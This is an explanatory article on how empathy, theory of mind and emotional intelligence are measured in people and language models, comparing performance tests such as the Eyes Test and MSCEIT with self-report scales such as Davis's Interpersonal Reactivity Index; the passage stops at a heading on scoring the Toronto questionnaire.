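# Ability and trait measures of empathy and theory of mind, in people and in language models

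## Two ways to measure how well someone understands others

Psychologists have two main ways of finding out how well someone understands other people. They can set a test with right answers, for instance by describing a situation and asking what the person in it most likely feels, or they can hand out a questionnaire on which people rate themselves. Researchers now give both to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the results look contradictory. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023 that newer ones have long since overtaken, averaged 79 per cent on five tests of emotional intelligence where people had averaged 56, as Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro found in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests* (2025). On two standard empathy questionnaires GPT-4 scored below people, according to Yu and colleagues (2025) in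 *Can Large Language Models Exhibit Cognitive and Affective Empathy as Humans?*

Both results can be right, because a test score and a questionnaire rating are different kinds of evidence. Psychologists had argued for decades about how the two relate before anyone used either on a language model.

### Theory of mind and the two kinds of empathy

Theory of mind is the capacity to infer what others believe, want, intend or feel. The usual definition, given in *At the heart of human communication* (2025), also includes attributing mental states to oneself. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff, who asked in 1978 whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind. A woman uses hers when she sees a colleague head for the wrong meeting room and realises that he never saw the email about the change. Children can represent other minds by about the age of four. By late adolescence they can follow a chain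 such as "I think that you think that he thinks", according to *Growing decision-making* (2026).

Empathy has a cognitive and an affective side. Cognitive empathy is understanding what another person thinks or feels, and affective empathy is sharing the feeling or responding to it with a feeling of one's own. If a friend jokes about having failed an exam, seeing that the friend is ashamed takes cognitive empathy, and wincing along takes affective empathy. The person wincing also has to know that the shame is the friend's. On this basis, *(State) empathy* (Heyers, Schrödter and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes empathy from emotional contagion, in which someone catches a mood and takes it for their own.

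Theory of mind and cognitive empathy overlap. Working out the friend's shame counts as both, because shame is an emotion as well as a mental state. The colleague's mistake about the room is a belief with no emotion in it, so whether understanding it counts as cognitive empathy depends on the definition. Heyers and colleagues limit cognitive empathy to emotional states, and treat emotion recognition, such as telling an angry face from a neutral one, as one part of it. *The Dual Facets of Emotion Perception in Adult Attachment Representations* (2026) also includes perspectives and intentions, which makes cognitive empathy nearly the same as theory of mind.

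Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024), in *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, tried to settle the vocabulary with a panel of 45 researchers. Eighty-five per cent agreed to replace "cognitive empathy" with "mentalizing", the ability to attribute mental states to oneself and others, and 82.5 per cent agreed to keep "empathy" for experiencing what others feel while distinguishing it from one's own state. The panel was not unanimous on any definition. The older terms also persist because the questionnaires use them. The Basic Empathy Scale, one of the two questionnaires that GPT-4 answered, gives separate scores for cognitive and affective empathy.

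Researchers still disagree about how independent affective and cognitive empathy are. The two rely on partly different brain circuits, which suggests some independence. Heyers and colleagues report an argument that affective empathy can occur without cognitive empathy but not the other way round, because understanding an emotion requires some representation of it in one's own body. High test scores from a language model, which has no body, are hard to reconcile with that argument unless the model passes the tests in a way that people do not.

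### Maximal and typical performance

Later work on emotional intelligence relies on a distinction drawn by the American psychologist Lee Cronbach. In 1949, and again in 1960, he divided tests into those of maximum performance, on which people try to score as high as they can, and those of typical performance, which investigate "not what the person can do but what he does". *Predicting Typical and Maximum Performance with Measures of Motivation and Abilities* (Klehe and Latham, 2008) quotes his example of courtesy at work. Almost anyone can be polite in a job interview, but the employer wants to know whether the new employee will still be polite on an ordinary day.

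In 1988 Sackett, Zedeck and Fogli extended the distinction from tests to job performance. They described a situation as maximal when people know that someone is evaluating them, have been told to do their best, and are evaluated for a short enough time to stay focused. Nearly everyone tries hard under these conditions, so the remaining differences in performance are mostly differences in ability. Without these conditions, effort varies too, and scores reflect both what people can do and what they choose to do. Sackett and his colleagues saw this as a continuum, with most real situations somewhere between the ends.

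Klehe and Latham tested the idea on 167 students in a Canadian MBA programme. Classmates rated each student's teamwork on the same 13 behaviours twice, once for typical conduct during the term and once for a five-day period of maximum performance. The researchers measured ability by what students knew about teamwork, and motivation by asking about past decisions and future intentions. Ability predicted teamwork in both conditions, while motivation predicted only typical teamwork. The two predictors correlated at .44, on a scale where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one, so they were related but far from interchangeable. Only 79 students supplied the motivation data. The contrast between the conditions was also fairly weak, because five days is a long time to sustain maximum effort, but the researchers chose that length to get more dependable ratings.

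Psychologists usually classify self-report scales as measures of typical performance, but the scales measure it only indirectly. For example, a questionnaire records whether an employee says she is courteous, not how she treats customers. Her answer is accurate only if she knows how she behaves and is willing to report it honestly.

### Emotional intelligence as an ability and as a trait

Cronbach's distinction became important to research on emotional intelligence because researchers had overlooked it. Salovey and Mayer published the first formal definition of emotional intelligence in 1990, and Goleman's 1995 bestseller made the idea famous. Some researchers soon wrote tests and others wrote questionnaires, and they all assumed that they were measuring the same thing. Pérez, Petrides and Furnham (2005), in *Measuring Trait Emotional Intelligence*, blame that assumption for a series of seemingly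 conflicting findings.

Petrides and Furnham distinguished two things to measure. Ability emotional intelligence is actual skill in reasoning about emotions, and measuring it requires a test of maximal performance. Trait emotional intelligence is a set of traits and "self-perceived abilities" (Petrides and Furnham, 2001, *Trait emotional intelligence*), and measuring it requires self-report. Petrides and Mavroveli (2018) say more plainly in *Theory and Applications of Trait Emotional Intelligence* that the trait concerns people's beliefs about their emotions. One of its 15 facets is "trait empathy". People who score high on it see themselves as capable of taking another person's perspective, but the score doesn't show whether they are.

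Under this distinction, ability emotional intelligence should correlate clearly with general intelligence, while trait emotional intelligence should not correlate with it strongly. There is also reason to expect self-ratings to measure the ability poorly. Pérez and colleagues note that people's estimates of their own cognitive abilities tend to correlate with their actual scores at around .30. Squaring that correlation gives the share of variation the two measures have in common, about 9 per cent.

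Mayer, Salovey and Caruso had proposed a different division, between "ability" models of emotional intelligence and "mixed" models that add personality traits. They classify models by the content of the theory, so a questionnaire could in principle measure an ability as long as its items were about abilities. Pérez and colleagues reject this. Their best evidence is that self-report measures correlate strongly with one another whichever kind of model they are based on, which suggests that an instrument's format influences scores more than the theory behind it.

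Petrides, who developed one of the leading trait questionnaires, goes further and doubts that tests of emotional ability can work. He and his co-authors argue that because feelings are subjective, a test's author has no clear standard for correct answers. One can reject this argument and still accept the distinction between ability and trait measures, because some questions about emotion have better and worse answers, even if many do not.

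### Construct and method

A construct is the quality that a researcher wants to know about, such as cognitive empathy. A method is the procedure that produces the number. It is easy to run them together, because researchers pair them by habit. Heyers and colleagues describe one such habit: questionnaires for "trait" empathy and performance tasks for "state" empathy. (By trait they mean a stable capacity and by state its expression in a particular situation. Petrides and Furnham contrast trait with ability, so the word does a different job in their work.)

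Researchers can measure a single construct, such as cognitive empathy, with different methods. They can ask people whether they are good at seeing another's point of view. They can also test people by telling them that an unpleasant supervisor has left Alfonso's workplace and asking whether Alfonso most likely feels regret, relief or something else. Affective empathy is harder to test because nobody can write an answer key for what a respondent ought to feel, so researchers mostly have to ask people about their own feelings.

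GPT-4 scored below people on the cognitive part of the questionnaires as well, so its two results cannot be explained entirely by a model having understanding, which tests measure, without feeling, which questionnaires measure. The change of method from tests to questionnaires might explain the lower cognitive score. The gap between understanding and feeling may still be part of the explanation, since the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) tentatively describes the research as showing that models are stronger in cognitive than in affective empathy.

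### Reliability, construct validity and factor structure

A bathroom scale that reads 70 kilos now and 74 a minute later has poor reliability: it does not give the same result when one repeats the measurement. Psychologists check reliability by giving an instrument twice or by seeing whether its parts agree. The usual figure for agreement among the parts is Cronbach's alpha. For *k* items with an average correlation of *r* between them, its standardised form is

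α = *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

A long questionnaire can look very reliable even when its items are only weakly correlated. Ten items with an average correlation of .2 give an alpha of .71, and forty give .91. Pérez and colleagues give an alpha of about .85 for Petrides's questionnaire. For the Multifactor Emotional Intelligence Scale, an early ability test, they give .70 to .80 for the total score but only .35 to .66 for two of its sections.

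Construct validity is how far a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. A maths exam full of long word problems will partly measure reading if the children taking it are still learning to read. It may do so quite reliably, since the same children will struggle each time. Petrides and Mavroveli make a similar criticism of the best-known ability test of emotional intelligence, the Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test. A high score, they argue, might come from a large vocabulary, conformity to social norms or theoretical knowledge about emotions, and it is impossible to tell which from the score alone. For a language model, which has learned from an enormous amount of text, theoretical knowledge is the obvious alternative explanation.

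Factor structure is the pattern of which items rise and fall together across respondents. Pupils with good marks in physics tend to have good marks in chemistry, and those who do well in French tend to do well in German, so someone who saw only the marks could guess that there is a talent for science and a talent for languages. Factor analysis looks for similar groupings among questionnaire items, and these can differ greatly from the ones the test's designer planned. Bar-On designed his Emotional Quotient Inventory with 133 items in 15 subscales. Petrides and Furnham gave it to 227 people and found a single factor, while another team, analysing individual items, found six. If the single factor is right, the 15 subscales mostly measure the same quality, each with some error.

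### How a language model takes a test

A language model's answers depend on two stages of training. In pretraining, developers train it to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of text. In post-training, they train it to act as an assistant, which includes how it describes itself and so matters a great deal for self-report questionnaires. To test the model, a researcher gives it a prompt containing the instructions and the items. The model computes a probability for each possible next token, and software usually samples from those probabilities, one token after another. The same question can therefore get different answers on different runs, so researchers repeat the test. Schlegel and colleagues gave each model the original instructions for human test-takers and as many items as would fit in one message. They used a separate conversation for each test, ran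 every test ten times, and reported the average and the spread.

On a test of emotion understanding, GPT-4's scores had a standard deviation of .02, compared with .13 among 200 students. The students' figure measures how much people differ from one another, while GPT-4's measures how much one system varies from run to run, which is closer to a measure of reliability. The study's significance tests still count sixty runs of six systems as sixty respondents, which makes the statistical evidence look stronger than it is.

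Prompts can also change the score. *An appraisal-based chain-of-emotion architecture for affective language model game agents* (2024) reports an experiment in which GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, answered items from the same emotion-understanding test. Its performance depended on whether it received the items without context, with earlier questions and answers, or with a request to appraise the situation first.

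Factor structure is even harder to establish for a model, because it can only be measured across respondents who differ, and one model under one prompt is a single respondent. Yu and colleagues therefore prompted the models to simulate a varied set of participants. Any structure in the resulting data may partly reflect which participants the researchers asked for.

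## How tests with right answers work

A performance test consists of a task and a key, which is the list of answers that earn points. For questions about other people's minds, the key is usually harder to write than the task, because two sensible people can look at the same face and disagree about whether it shows worry or boredom. A psychologist scoring their answers has to decide which one earns the point, and much of the argument over these tests is about how to make that decision.

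### Stories about beliefs, lies and blunders

The best-known test of theory of mind is the false-belief task, which Wimmer and Perner devised for young children. *Can theory of mind deficits be measured reliably* describes a typical story, in which a boy puts an object in a cupboard and goes out to play, and his mother moves it while he is gone. The child being tested has to predict where the boy will look when he comes back. The right answer is the cupboard, since he doesn't know about the move, but a child who cannot set aside her own knowledge will name the new location. In a harder, second-order version, the boy secretly sees his mother move the object, and the child has to predict where the mother thinks he will look.

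A child can also fail by losing track of the story, so researchers add control questions. In one task from *Picture book reading on the development of preschoolers in rural areas*, a child sees what is in a container and then says whether someone who has not looked inside knows what is there. The child earns the point only by also answering a memory question correctly.

Children master the basic task from about age four, and healthy adults usually get nearly everything right even on more complex versions (Breil, Kanske and colleagues, 2021, *A revised instrument for the assessment of empathy and Theory of Mind*). The task is therefore nearly useless for telling adults apart.

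Francesca Happé's Strange Stories are harder. They involve double bluffs, mistakes, persuasion and white lies. In one, a girl hoping for a rabbit for Christmas unwraps a set of encyclopaedias and tells her parents it is just what she wanted. The test-taker explains why she said so. Under the usual scoring, an answer about sparing her parents' feelings earns two points, a vaguer one such as "she's a nice girl" earns one, and "she likes encyclopaedias" earns none. The test also includes control stories, which according to *Enhancing Pragmatic Communication in Healthy Aging* require only explicit information and logical inference. Someone who does badly on both kinds of story probably has trouble with stories in general.

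Faux pas tests use stories in which someone says something hurtful without meaning to. For example, a woman visiting a friend's new house tells her to get rid of the horrible curtains, which the friend has just bought. The test-taker has to notice the blunder and say who made it. In the children's version in *The influence of children's theory of mind and sibling relationship quality*, children earn the point only if they notice the blunder and name the right character, and those who miss it are asked no further questions. Adult versions also ask whether the speaker knew her friend had just bought the curtains and how the friend felt.

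### Faces, situations and feelings

The Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, or Eyes Test, uses photographs instead of stories. Simon Baron-Cohen and his colleagues at Cambridge published the current version in 2001. It has 36 black-and-white photographs of the area around a person's eyes, each with four words, and the test-taker picks the word that best describes what the person is thinking or feeling. For one photograph the choices are aghast, baffled, distrustful and terrified, and the keyed answer is distrustful. Each answer that matches the key earns a point, so guessing would give about 9 out of 36. Higgins, Savalei and colleagues (2025), in *Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test Scores Demonstrate Poor Structural Properties*, found average scores between 24.5 and 27.7 in nine large samples. Researchers have used the test in more than 1,500 studies.

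The question about Alfonso and his unpleasant supervisor comes from the Situational Test of Emotional Understanding, by Carolyn MacCann and Richard Roberts. It has 42 short descriptions of events, each followed by five emotions, and test-takers choose the one the person would most likely feel. Some items name a person and a setting, while others describe only the situation, such as something unwanted coming to an end.

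The Mayer-Salovey-Caruso test, known as the MSCEIT, measures a wider range of abilities. Its original version has 141 items in eight tasks, two for each of four abilities: perceiving emotions, using them to help thinking, understanding them and managing them. In one task, people rate how much happiness a face shows on a five-point scale. In another, they work out which simpler emotions combine to make a complex one. Mayer, Caruso and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring emotional intelligence with the MSCEIT 2*, describe a revision with 83 scored items, in which multiple choice and ranking replace most of the rating scales. They changed the format because some people habitually use the high end of a rating scale and others the low end, whatever they see in the face.

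On the Multifaceted Empathy Test, people look at photographs of others in emotional situations. They identify the emotion, such as jubilation, frustration or terror, and rate how strongly they share it. Breil and colleagues combine the same two elements in a video test for adolescents, the EmpaToM-Y. After watching someone talk for about 15 seconds about an episode in their life, participants rate their own mood and then answer a multiple-choice question, either about what the speaker thinks or, as a control, about the facts. The score for sharing feelings is the average mood after neutral videos minus the average mood after sad ones. The researchers told participants to rate their mood spontaneously but to choose their answers carefully, which comes close to asking for typical and maximal performance in the same sitting. In both instruments, only the tasks with right answers are performance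 tests, since the ratings are self-reports that people give on the spot.

### Four ways of fixing the right answer

In a false-belief task, the correct answer follows from the logic of the story. Given what the boy saw, and assuming people act on what they believe, he will look in the cupboard, regardless of what most people would answer. Scoring is a little less strict for the Strange Stories, because a rater has to judge whether an explanation in the test-taker's own words is good enough.

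MacCann and Roberts based their answer key on appraisal theories of emotion, which hold that an emotion follows from how someone judges an event, such as whether they wanted it or whether someone else caused it. On this view, people feel relief when something unwanted stops, so "relief" is the correct answer for Alfonso and "joy" scores nothing, even though he might well feel joy if he had been counting the days. Mayer and colleagues object that not everyone will accept any one theory, and that even a good theory fits the evidence imperfectly, so a key based on it will mark some reasonable answers wrong.

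The original MSCEIT scored each answer by the proportion of a reference group, either the public or experts, that chose it. According to *Emotional intelligence and academic performance in first and final year medical students*, the public group was a sample of 5,000 people and the expert group was 21 emotion researchers.

Wilhelm (2005), in *Measures of Emotional Intelligence*, gives an example with a photograph of a face. Of the public, 10 per cent see no happiness in it, 10 per cent see extreme happiness, and the rest choose one of the three options in between, with 40 per cent on the middle one. Suppose that 17 of the 21 experts choose the fourth option and the other four choose the third. The two keys then look like this:

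| Answer | Points under the public's key | Points under the experts' key |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no happiness) | .10 | 0 |
| 2 | .20 | 0 |
| 3 | .40 | .19 |
| 4 | .20 | .81 |
| 5 (extreme happiness) | .10 | 0 |

If Ana answers 3 and Ben answers 4, Ana gets twice as many points as Ben under the public's key, but Ben gets more than four times as many as Ana under the experts' key. Random guessing would average .20 under either key, because the points for the five options add up to 1. So if the experts are right about this face, Ben sees what most people miss but gets no more under the public's key than he would average by guessing. Early critics of majority scoring objected that it may fail to identify the people who are best at understanding emotions. It also favours anyone who can predict the popular answer, which matters when the test-taker is a language model.

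Mayer and Salovey originally defended majority scoring on the grounds that emotional expressions and language have evolved. A frown can be compared to a word, whose meaning depends on how people in general use and understand it. Wilhelm adds that many areas of human knowledge have no universally accepted standard of correctness, and that job-selection tests use consensus scoring successfully.

Real keys also disagree much less than the ones in the example. MSCEIT scores based on the public's key correlate very highly with scores based on the experts' key. But Wilhelm argues that this isn't enough to justify the scoring. If emotion researchers mostly share the public's impressions of faces, their agreement with the public isn't evidence that either group is right. He also cites a comparison in which different ways of computing a consensus did not agree well enough with one another.

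For the MSCEIT 2, Mayer and colleagues tried to make expert judgement more like marking an exam. They gave eight psychologists 12- to 22-page manuals summarising the relevant research, and asked them to mark every option as worth full, partial or no credit and to discuss their disagreements. The panel discarded six of the 159 items. The researchers call this "veridical scoring", meaning scoring by what is true, and it is surely better than counting the first impressions of experts who never speak to one another. Judgement still affects which answers earn points, though. When the video items turned out to be too easy, the researchers made them harder by withdrawing the partial credit that the panel had given to some answers.

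The right answers in the Eyes Test come from its authors' judgement and a majority vote. The authors chose a target word for each photograph and tried out 40 items on 225 people. They kept an item if at least half of the group picked the target and no more than a quarter picked the same wrong word, which left 36. In seven of the nine samples that Higgins and colleagues studied, at least one item failed these conditions, and one item, with the target "cautious", failed in six. In a study in China, more than 60 per cent of participants chose the same wrong word for one photograph and fewer than 30 per cent chose the target, so the researchers changed the answer key.

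An alternative is to ask the person in the photograph what they felt, which researchers have tried under the name "target scoring". It suits only some questions, and some people respond to events in unusual ways. An actor posing for a photograph may feel nothing in particular, and researchers usually can't find out what a stranger in a video clip felt. For this reason, *Introducing the Naturalistic Expression Labeling Task (NELT)* (Talipski, Palermo and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "expression labelling" instead of "expression recognition". On most such tests, a correct answer is one that agrees with a consensus or with the label in an image database.

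### How scores relate to general intelligence

If these tests measure an ability, their scores should correlate with scores on intelligence tests, and they do, modestly. Wilhelm cites a meta-analysis (a study that pools the results of many others) that found a correlation of .33 between general mental ability and the predecessor of the MSCEIT. For the Eyes Test, *The relationship between subconstructs of empathy and general cognitive ability* (Inzunza, Brown and colleagues, 2022) reports a correlation of .09 from an early study, too small to distinguish from zero, and .24 from a later meta-analysis. For tests of emotion perception in general, Talipski and colleagues cite a pooled correlation of .19. Nearly all of that evidence comes from tests with posed faces. In Talipski and colleagues' own studies, a test with natural expressions correlated more strongly with cognitive ability than a matching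 test with posed ones.

Squaring these figures, apart from the early .09, gives between 4 and 11 per cent of variation in common. Mayer and colleagues expect a much closer relation. They regard emotional intelligence as one of several "broad intelligences", such as verbal or spatial ability, that sit below general intelligence in a hierarchy, and they put its correlations with the others at around .60. They arrive at that figure after adjusting for unreliability, which matters because errors of measurement weaken a correlation. The standard correction divides the observed correlation by the square root of the product of the two reliabilities:

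*r*(corrected) = *r*(observed) / √(reliability of test 1 × reliability of test 2)

An Italian version of the Eyes Test has a reliability of about .60, and a common test of abstract reasoning has a reliability of .84. Correcting for these reliabilities raises the correlation from .24 to about .34, so unreliability explains some of the difference between .24 and .60, but not most of it. The .60 is also an average of correlations that vary a lot. Mayer and colleagues note that emotional and spatial ability hardly correlate.

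These correlations are hard to interpret. Wilhelm points out that items with long descriptions may correlate with verbal intelligence simply because they demand reading comprehension. Some MSCEIT tasks correlate much more with acquired knowledge than with the ability to solve unfamiliar problems, which fits Petrides and Mavroveli's suspicion about vocabulary and theoretical knowledge. Retest scores also fit badly with the idea that these are ordinary ability tests. People usually improve when they take an intelligence test a second time, but on the predecessor of the MSCEIT, scores fell on nine of the twelve tasks and did not change on the other three.

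### Agreement among the tests

If several tests all measure theory of mind, people who do well on one should do well on the others. Gernsbacher and Yergeau (2019), in *Empirical Failures of the Claim That Autistic People Lack a Theory of Mind*, argue that this is often not the case. Across 27 samples, scores on the Strange Stories and the Eyes Test had an average correlation of .089, and the confidence interval included zero. In several fairly large samples, Strange Stories scores also did not correlate significantly with scores on a test in which people interpret the movements of animated triangles. Poor reliability cannot explain a correlation as low as .089, because even if both tests had a reliability of .60, correcting for it would raise the correlation only to .15.

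One exception is *Predictive context biases binocular rivalry in children and adults*, which reports a correlation of .42 between the Eyes Test and the Strange Stories. But Eyes Test scores in that study also correlated at .35 with the control stories, which are about physical events and require no mind-reading. The sample also included both children and adults, and scores on any abilities that improve with age will correlate in such a group. Reading skill and attention could produce much of the result.

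François Quesque and Yves Rossetti proposed in 2020 that the tests disagree because some of them do not measure theory of mind. According to *The impact of state and trait general and social anxiety*, they argue that a test of theory of mind must require the test-taker to attribute a mental state to someone else and to keep that state distinct from her own. The false-belief task meets both conditions, because a child who answers from her own knowledge gets it wrong. According to *The theory of mind construct in adulthood*, the Strange Stories also meet both, but the Eyes Test and the animated shapes do not. A person can do well on the Eyes Test by sorting expressions into categories, without representing what the person in the photograph is thinking about, and she has no conflicting belief of her own to set aside.

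Baron-Cohen's account of the Eyes Test is fairly similar. *What Do You Have in Mind?* reports his group's suggestion that people quickly and unconsciously match the photograph with memories of similar expressions and with a mental dictionary of words for mental states. The two sides seem to agree more or less on what test-takers do, but disagree about whether it counts as theory of mind. If Quesque and Rossetti are right, the correlation of .089 is a serious problem for using the Eyes Test to measure theory of mind, but much less of a problem for using false-belief tasks or the Strange Stories.

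The MSCEIT has a similar problem within a single test. Mayer and colleagues predicted that one general factor would account for scores on the MSCEIT 2, but it did not in a sample of 3,000 North Americans. A model with four factors, one for each ability, fitted better and met the standard they had set in advance. However, two of the factors, understanding and managing emotions, correlated at .91, so it is doubtful that they are separate abilities. When 221 people took both the original test and the revision, their overall scores correlated at .69 even after corrections for unreliability and for the narrow range of scores in the sample. Two tests of the same thing by the same team therefore share only about half of their variation. The team had expected a moderate correlation because they replaced nearly all the items and changed the scoring. Scores for understanding emotions, where the format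 changed least, correlated at .93.

The MSCEIT 2 is also less precise for people who do well on it. On a scale where the average is 100, the margin of error is about 9 points either way for a score of 85 and about 15 for a score of 130.

### The dispute over the Eyes Test

The Eyes Test has attracted the most criticism, partly because so much research depends on it. One complaint is that it measures vocabulary. Someone who reads eyes well can still miss an item because she doesn't know the word "despondent." A large vocabulary can also help someone rule out two of the four words and guess between the others. The test includes a glossary to address part of this problem, but definitions do little to clarify fine distinctions between words or to prevent guessing by elimination.

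Researchers have tested the complaint by removing the answer choices. In an experiment that Higgins and colleagues describe, people saw the 36 photographs and answered in their own words. Fewer than 10 per cent of the answers were similar in meaning to the keyed word, and only about 40 per cent agreed with it on whether the state was positive, negative or neutral. In *Response format changes the reading the mind in the eyes test performance*, Lim, Brewer and colleagues (2023) found that both autistic and non-autistic adults did better with multiple choice than with open answers. People recognise many things that they cannot name unprompted, which could explain why so few answers matched the keyed word. It is a weaker explanation for the disagreement over whether a state was positive, negative or neutral, because calling a state pleasant or unpleasant takes hardly any vocabulary. The four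 answer choices seem to supply much of the information that people appear to be reading in the eyes.

The scores also have a weak structure. In seven of the nine samples that Higgins and colleagues analysed, the average correlation between items was below .15, so people who did well on one photograph were only slightly more likely to do well on another. Reliability ranged from .55 to .85 and fell below the conventional minimum of .70 in three samples. Neither a single factor nor separate factors for positive, negative and neutral items fitted the data well. Careless participants may explain some of this, but researchers had removed inattentive people from three of the samples, and two of those were no better than the rest.

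All 36 photographs in the test show the eyes of white people. McLean Hospital's *Study Finds Deep Biases in Standard Measures of Social Cognition* (2019) reports research by Laura Germine and her colleagues suggesting that the test may be inaccurate for people who are not white or who have less education.

In a review of 1,461 studies that used the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test, Higgins and three co-authors found that only 37 per cent reported any evidence of validity, and that the evidence was often poor. They recommended abandoning the test, and its critics made their case to a wider audience in The Transmitter's *It's past time to stop using the Reading the Mind in the Eyes Test*. Murphy and Hall (2024), in *How a strong measurement validity review can go astray*, replied that the review confused researchers' failure to report evidence of validity with the test's lack of it. They also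 thought the reviewers had paid too much attention to how the items fit together and too little to how scores relate to other measures, and they concluded that abandoning the test was unwarranted. Higgins and her co-authors conceded very little, answering in *Why most research based on the Reading the Mind in the Eyes* (2024) that most studies using the test lack support and are impossible to interpret.

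Murphy and Hall are right that a test can sample many different expressions, have weakly correlated items for that reason, and still rank people consistently. In the Italian version, for example, the items agree only moderately, with a reliability of .605, but people's scores on two occasions agree at .833. A test could also produce consistent scores by measuring vocabulary, though, so this defence needs evidence that the scores are related to understanding people. Inzunza and colleagues cite one such link, a small correlation of .21 with performance on more complex mentalizing tasks among 279 people.

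Defenders also point out that the test separates autistic from non-autistic adults. *Do Adults with High Functioning Autism or Asperger Syndrome Differ in Empathy* takes this as a sign that the test measures some of the core features of autism. The difference is evidence that the test measures theory of mind only if one already accepts that autistic adults are worse at theory of mind. Gernsbacher and Yergeau reject that claim, in part because the tests used to support it agree so poorly with one another.

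## How self-report scales work

A self-report scale also has a scoring key, but the key only sets which answers raise the total. The researcher usually cannot check whether an answer is true. The instructions for the Toronto Empathy Questionnaire tell people that there are no right or wrong answers. Most of the difficulty with these scales therefore lies in what the items ask and how people answer them.

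### Building a scale

Mark Davis developed the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, which researchers still use widely, because he was dissatisfied with questionnaires that gave a single empathy score. In *A Multidimensional Approach to Individual Differences in Empathy*, Davis (1980) argued that a single score hides whether someone is good at taking other people's perspectives, reacts to them emotionally, or both. He began by asking 452 people how well each of more than 50 statements described them. Factor analysis sorted the statements into four main groups. He wrote more items to fit those groups, gave 45 items to another 427 students, and kept the seven items in each group that belonged to it most clearly. The same four groups appeared when about 1,160 new students answered the final 28 items.

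Each group became a subscale. When a cyclist falls off her bike in front of a crowd, someone high in personal distress becomes overwhelmed, while someone high in empathic concern feels sorry for her. Someone high in perspective taking imagines what it is like to lie there with everybody staring. The fantasy subscale measures how much people get caught up in the lives of characters in books and films.

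People rate each of a subscale's seven statements from 0 ("does not describe me well") to 4 ("describes me very well"), so each subscale runs from 0 to 28. Perspective taking and empathic concern correlated at only about .3, and people who scored higher on perspective taking tended to score slightly lower on personal distress. If researchers added up all four subscales, people who said they panic in emergencies would get a higher empathy score. Konrath (2013), in *A critical analysis of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index*, therefore advises using the subscales separately. The subscales are moderately reliable. When students answered again after about two months, their two scores on each subscale correlated at .61 to .81.

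Two later questionnaires divide empathy into a cognitive and an affective part. Jolliffe and Farrington developed the Basic Empathy Scale by giving 40 items to 363 adolescents aged about 15 and using factor analysis to cut the items to 20 (*Development and validation of the Basic Empathy Scale*, 2006). They checked the result a year later with 357 other adolescents at the same schools. Eleven of the items are affective and nine cognitive, according to *Basic Empathy Scale (BES)*, a page about the Portuguese version. The Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy (QCAE) has 31 items taken from four older questionnaires, including Davis's. Reniers and her colleagues report in *The QCAE* (2011) that the items formed five factors, which they grouped into cognitive and affective empathy.

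The Toronto Empathy Questionnaire (Spreng, McKinnon and colleagues, 2009) has the opposite aim, which is to measure what the existing questionnaires have in common. The researchers gave 142 items, most of them from published scales, to 200 students and made the factor analysis produce a single factor. Fifty-five items were related to it strongly enough, and the researchers kept the 16 that worked best together. The full set of items was not very unified, since the strongest factor accounted for less than 14 per cent of the variation in answers. The final questionnaire has a Cronbach's alpha of .85 to .87, which is to be expected because its items were chosen for agreeing with one another. The researchers don't claim that empathy itself is a single thing.

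The items that were kept are mainly about emotion. Among the 200 students, Toronto scores correlated at .74 with Davis's empathic concern and at .35 with his perspective taking. Four Toronto items are reworded versions of empathic concern items, but the correlation with empathic concern was still .71 without them.

### Skills, habits, feelings and values

An item can ask about a person's skill ("I am good at predicting how someone will feel") or about a habit, such as trying to see all sides of a disagreement before making a decision. It can also ask about a feeling ("I become irritated when someone cries") or a value ("I find it silly for people to cry out of happiness"). The cognitive subscales and the Toronto questionnaire contain very different mixtures of these:

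| Scale or subscale | Skill | Habit | Feeling | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis's perspective taking (7 items) | 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Basic Empathy Scale, cognitive (9 items) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QCAE, "perspective taking" (10 items) | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| QCAE, "online simulation" (9 items) | 3 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Toronto questionnaire (16 items) | 2 | 1 | 10 | 3 |

A few items could go in more than one column. Having no sympathy for people who cause their own serious illnesses, for example, is a lack of feeling, but it also depends on a view about blame. Spreng and colleagues sort the Toronto items differently and count only one as being about understanding what others feel.

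Five of Davis's seven perspective-taking items contain the word "try". A man who always tries to see things from his wife's point of view, but always gets it wrong, can truthfully give himself full marks on all five, and on a sixth item about listening to other people's arguments. Even if he scores zero on the seventh by admitting that he finds it very difficult to see another person's viewpoint, his total is 24 out of 28, compared with an average of about 17 for the men in Davis's sample. A woman who sees at once what others are thinking, and so seldom has to try, could score lower than he does.

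Researchers have not always distinguished trying to take another person's perspective from succeeding. Davis describes the perspective-taking subscale as measuring "spontaneous attempts" to adopt other people's perspectives, but later in the same paper refers to "perspective-taking ability". *Alterations in empathic responding among women with posttraumatic stress disorder* also describes it as a measure of ability. *When Is Prosocial Behavior Intuitive?* (D'Ecclesiis, Pancotto and colleagues, 2026) says it measures a tendency, which fits the items much better.

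Subscale names add to the confusion. EMERGE's *Questionnaire of Cognitive and Affective Empathy (QCAE)*, a page in an online catalogue of survey measures, lists all 31 items, including five of Davis's perspective-taking items under "online simulation". The QCAE's own "perspective taking" subscale has ten other items, such as being able to tell when someone is hiding an emotion. Two studies could therefore both report results for perspective taking without sharing a single question. The QCAE's affective half also includes a cognitive item, about finding it hard to see why some things upset people so much.

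The cognitive items of the Basic Empathy Scale all concern success at understanding other people's feelings. One item, as listed in EMERGE's *Basic Empathy Scale*, is "I can usually work out when my friends are scared". Success is closer to what psychologists mean by cognitive empathy, but a person who misreads a frightened friend may never find out. *The Varieties of Self-Reported Empathic Tendencies* (Murphy, 2019) cites earlier research showing that people are poor judges of their own cognitive empathy. Murphy suspects that many empathy researchers missed these warnings because they used other terms, such as "interpersonal sensitivity" and "mindreading".

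Scales also differ in which feelings their items cover. Davis's empathic concern items are mostly about people who are suffering or being treated badly, whereas the Basic Empathy Scale also covers happiness, and the first Toronto item is about getting excited when someone else is. Murphy gave more than 200 possible empathy items to 712 people and found that catching others' good moods was clearly distinct from catching their bad ones. A person who shares her friends' happiness but not their sadness could therefore score high on one scale and low on another.

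### Scoring the Toronto questionnaire

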